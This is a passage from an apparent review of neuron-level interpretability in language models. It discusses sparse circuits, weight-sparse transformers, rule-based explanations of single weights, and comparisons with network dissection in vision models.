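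They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

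One neuron had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing that neuron alone made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals. This is stronger causal evidence than anyone has for the sentiment neuron, because the change in the answers is specific and appears across many questions.

These results conflict with *Towards Monosemanticity* less than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues asked whether a neuron has one meaning across all kinds of text, and found that it usually doesn't. Arora and colleagues asked whether a few neurons are enough for one task. A neuron that responds to both verbs and web addresses has more than one meaning, but it may still work well in a circuit for verbs, because the test sentences contain no web addresses. The models also differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs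 may make neurons sparser.

The comparison with autoencoders also has a weakness, because the autoencoders were trained on the blocks' outputs or the residual stream, not on the neurons' activations. Training one on those activations would be a fairer test. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 257 neurons for one question about Dallas are still too many for a person to read easily.

### Training models to have readable neurons

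Another option is to train a model whose neurons have clear meanings from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, and concluded that it wouldn't work for language models. They illustrated their argument with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token.

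If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing overlaps.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with few inputs and outputs is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

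On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. Karpathy and colleagues had found a unit that responded inside quotation marks in 2015, but in the sparse model's circuit one can follow every step.

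Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence than a plausible label, because the prediction could have been wrong.

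Gao and colleagues hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to examine. Some neurons still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks, so the argument from *Towards Monosemanticity* may still partly apply. The main obstacle is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have tried to link a small sparse model to an ordinary one, so that a change in the first carries over to the second. In an early test, changing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model also changed the ordinary model's prediction.

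Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights, which are smaller units than neurons. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover very little. A rule had to score at least 75% on both measures.

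| Share of non-zero weights with a good rule | On the text used to write the rule | On ten other samples of text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models clearly did better, though most of their weights still had no good rule. In Pythia-70m, nearly all the apparent explanations failed on new text. Network dissection chose and scored its labels on the same images, so some of its weaker labels may also fail on new images.

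### How close is the parallel with vision?

MLP neurons are the closest counterpart in language models to the units that network dissection labelled, because an activation function acts on each one separately. In both language and vision models, some neurons have a clear meaning, many respond to unrelated things, and learned directions are easier to interpret. Labels based on the strongest activations also looked better than they were in both. De Varda and colleagues found that language-model units do better than random rotations but worse than the best rotation, which is also a fair description of the vision results.

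The parallel doesn't hold in the residual stream. No activation function acts on its coordinates one by one, so there was little reason to expect a sentiment neuron there. Tigges and colleagues found that their directions were spread over many coordinates, and said they had expected this for that reason. The sentiment neuron came from an LSTM, whose gates act on each unit. The 2017 neuron and the 2023 direction were therefore found in different kinds of network and measured in different places, so the two results can't show that directions explain the same thing better than neurons do.

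Language researchers drew on this earlier work. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues cite network dissection, the sentiment neuron and both sides of the dispute about ablation. Tigges and colleagues cite the sentiment neuron as a predecessor and note that a sentiment neuron is itself a linear representation. *Towards Monosemanticity* cites earlier work on units in recurrent networks, image classifiers and GANs, and Chris Olah worked on both that paper and *Zoom In*. The return to neurons is less closely connected to vision research. Arora and colleagues don't cite network dissection, and start from Smolensky's 1986 argument that concepts need not line up with single neurons.
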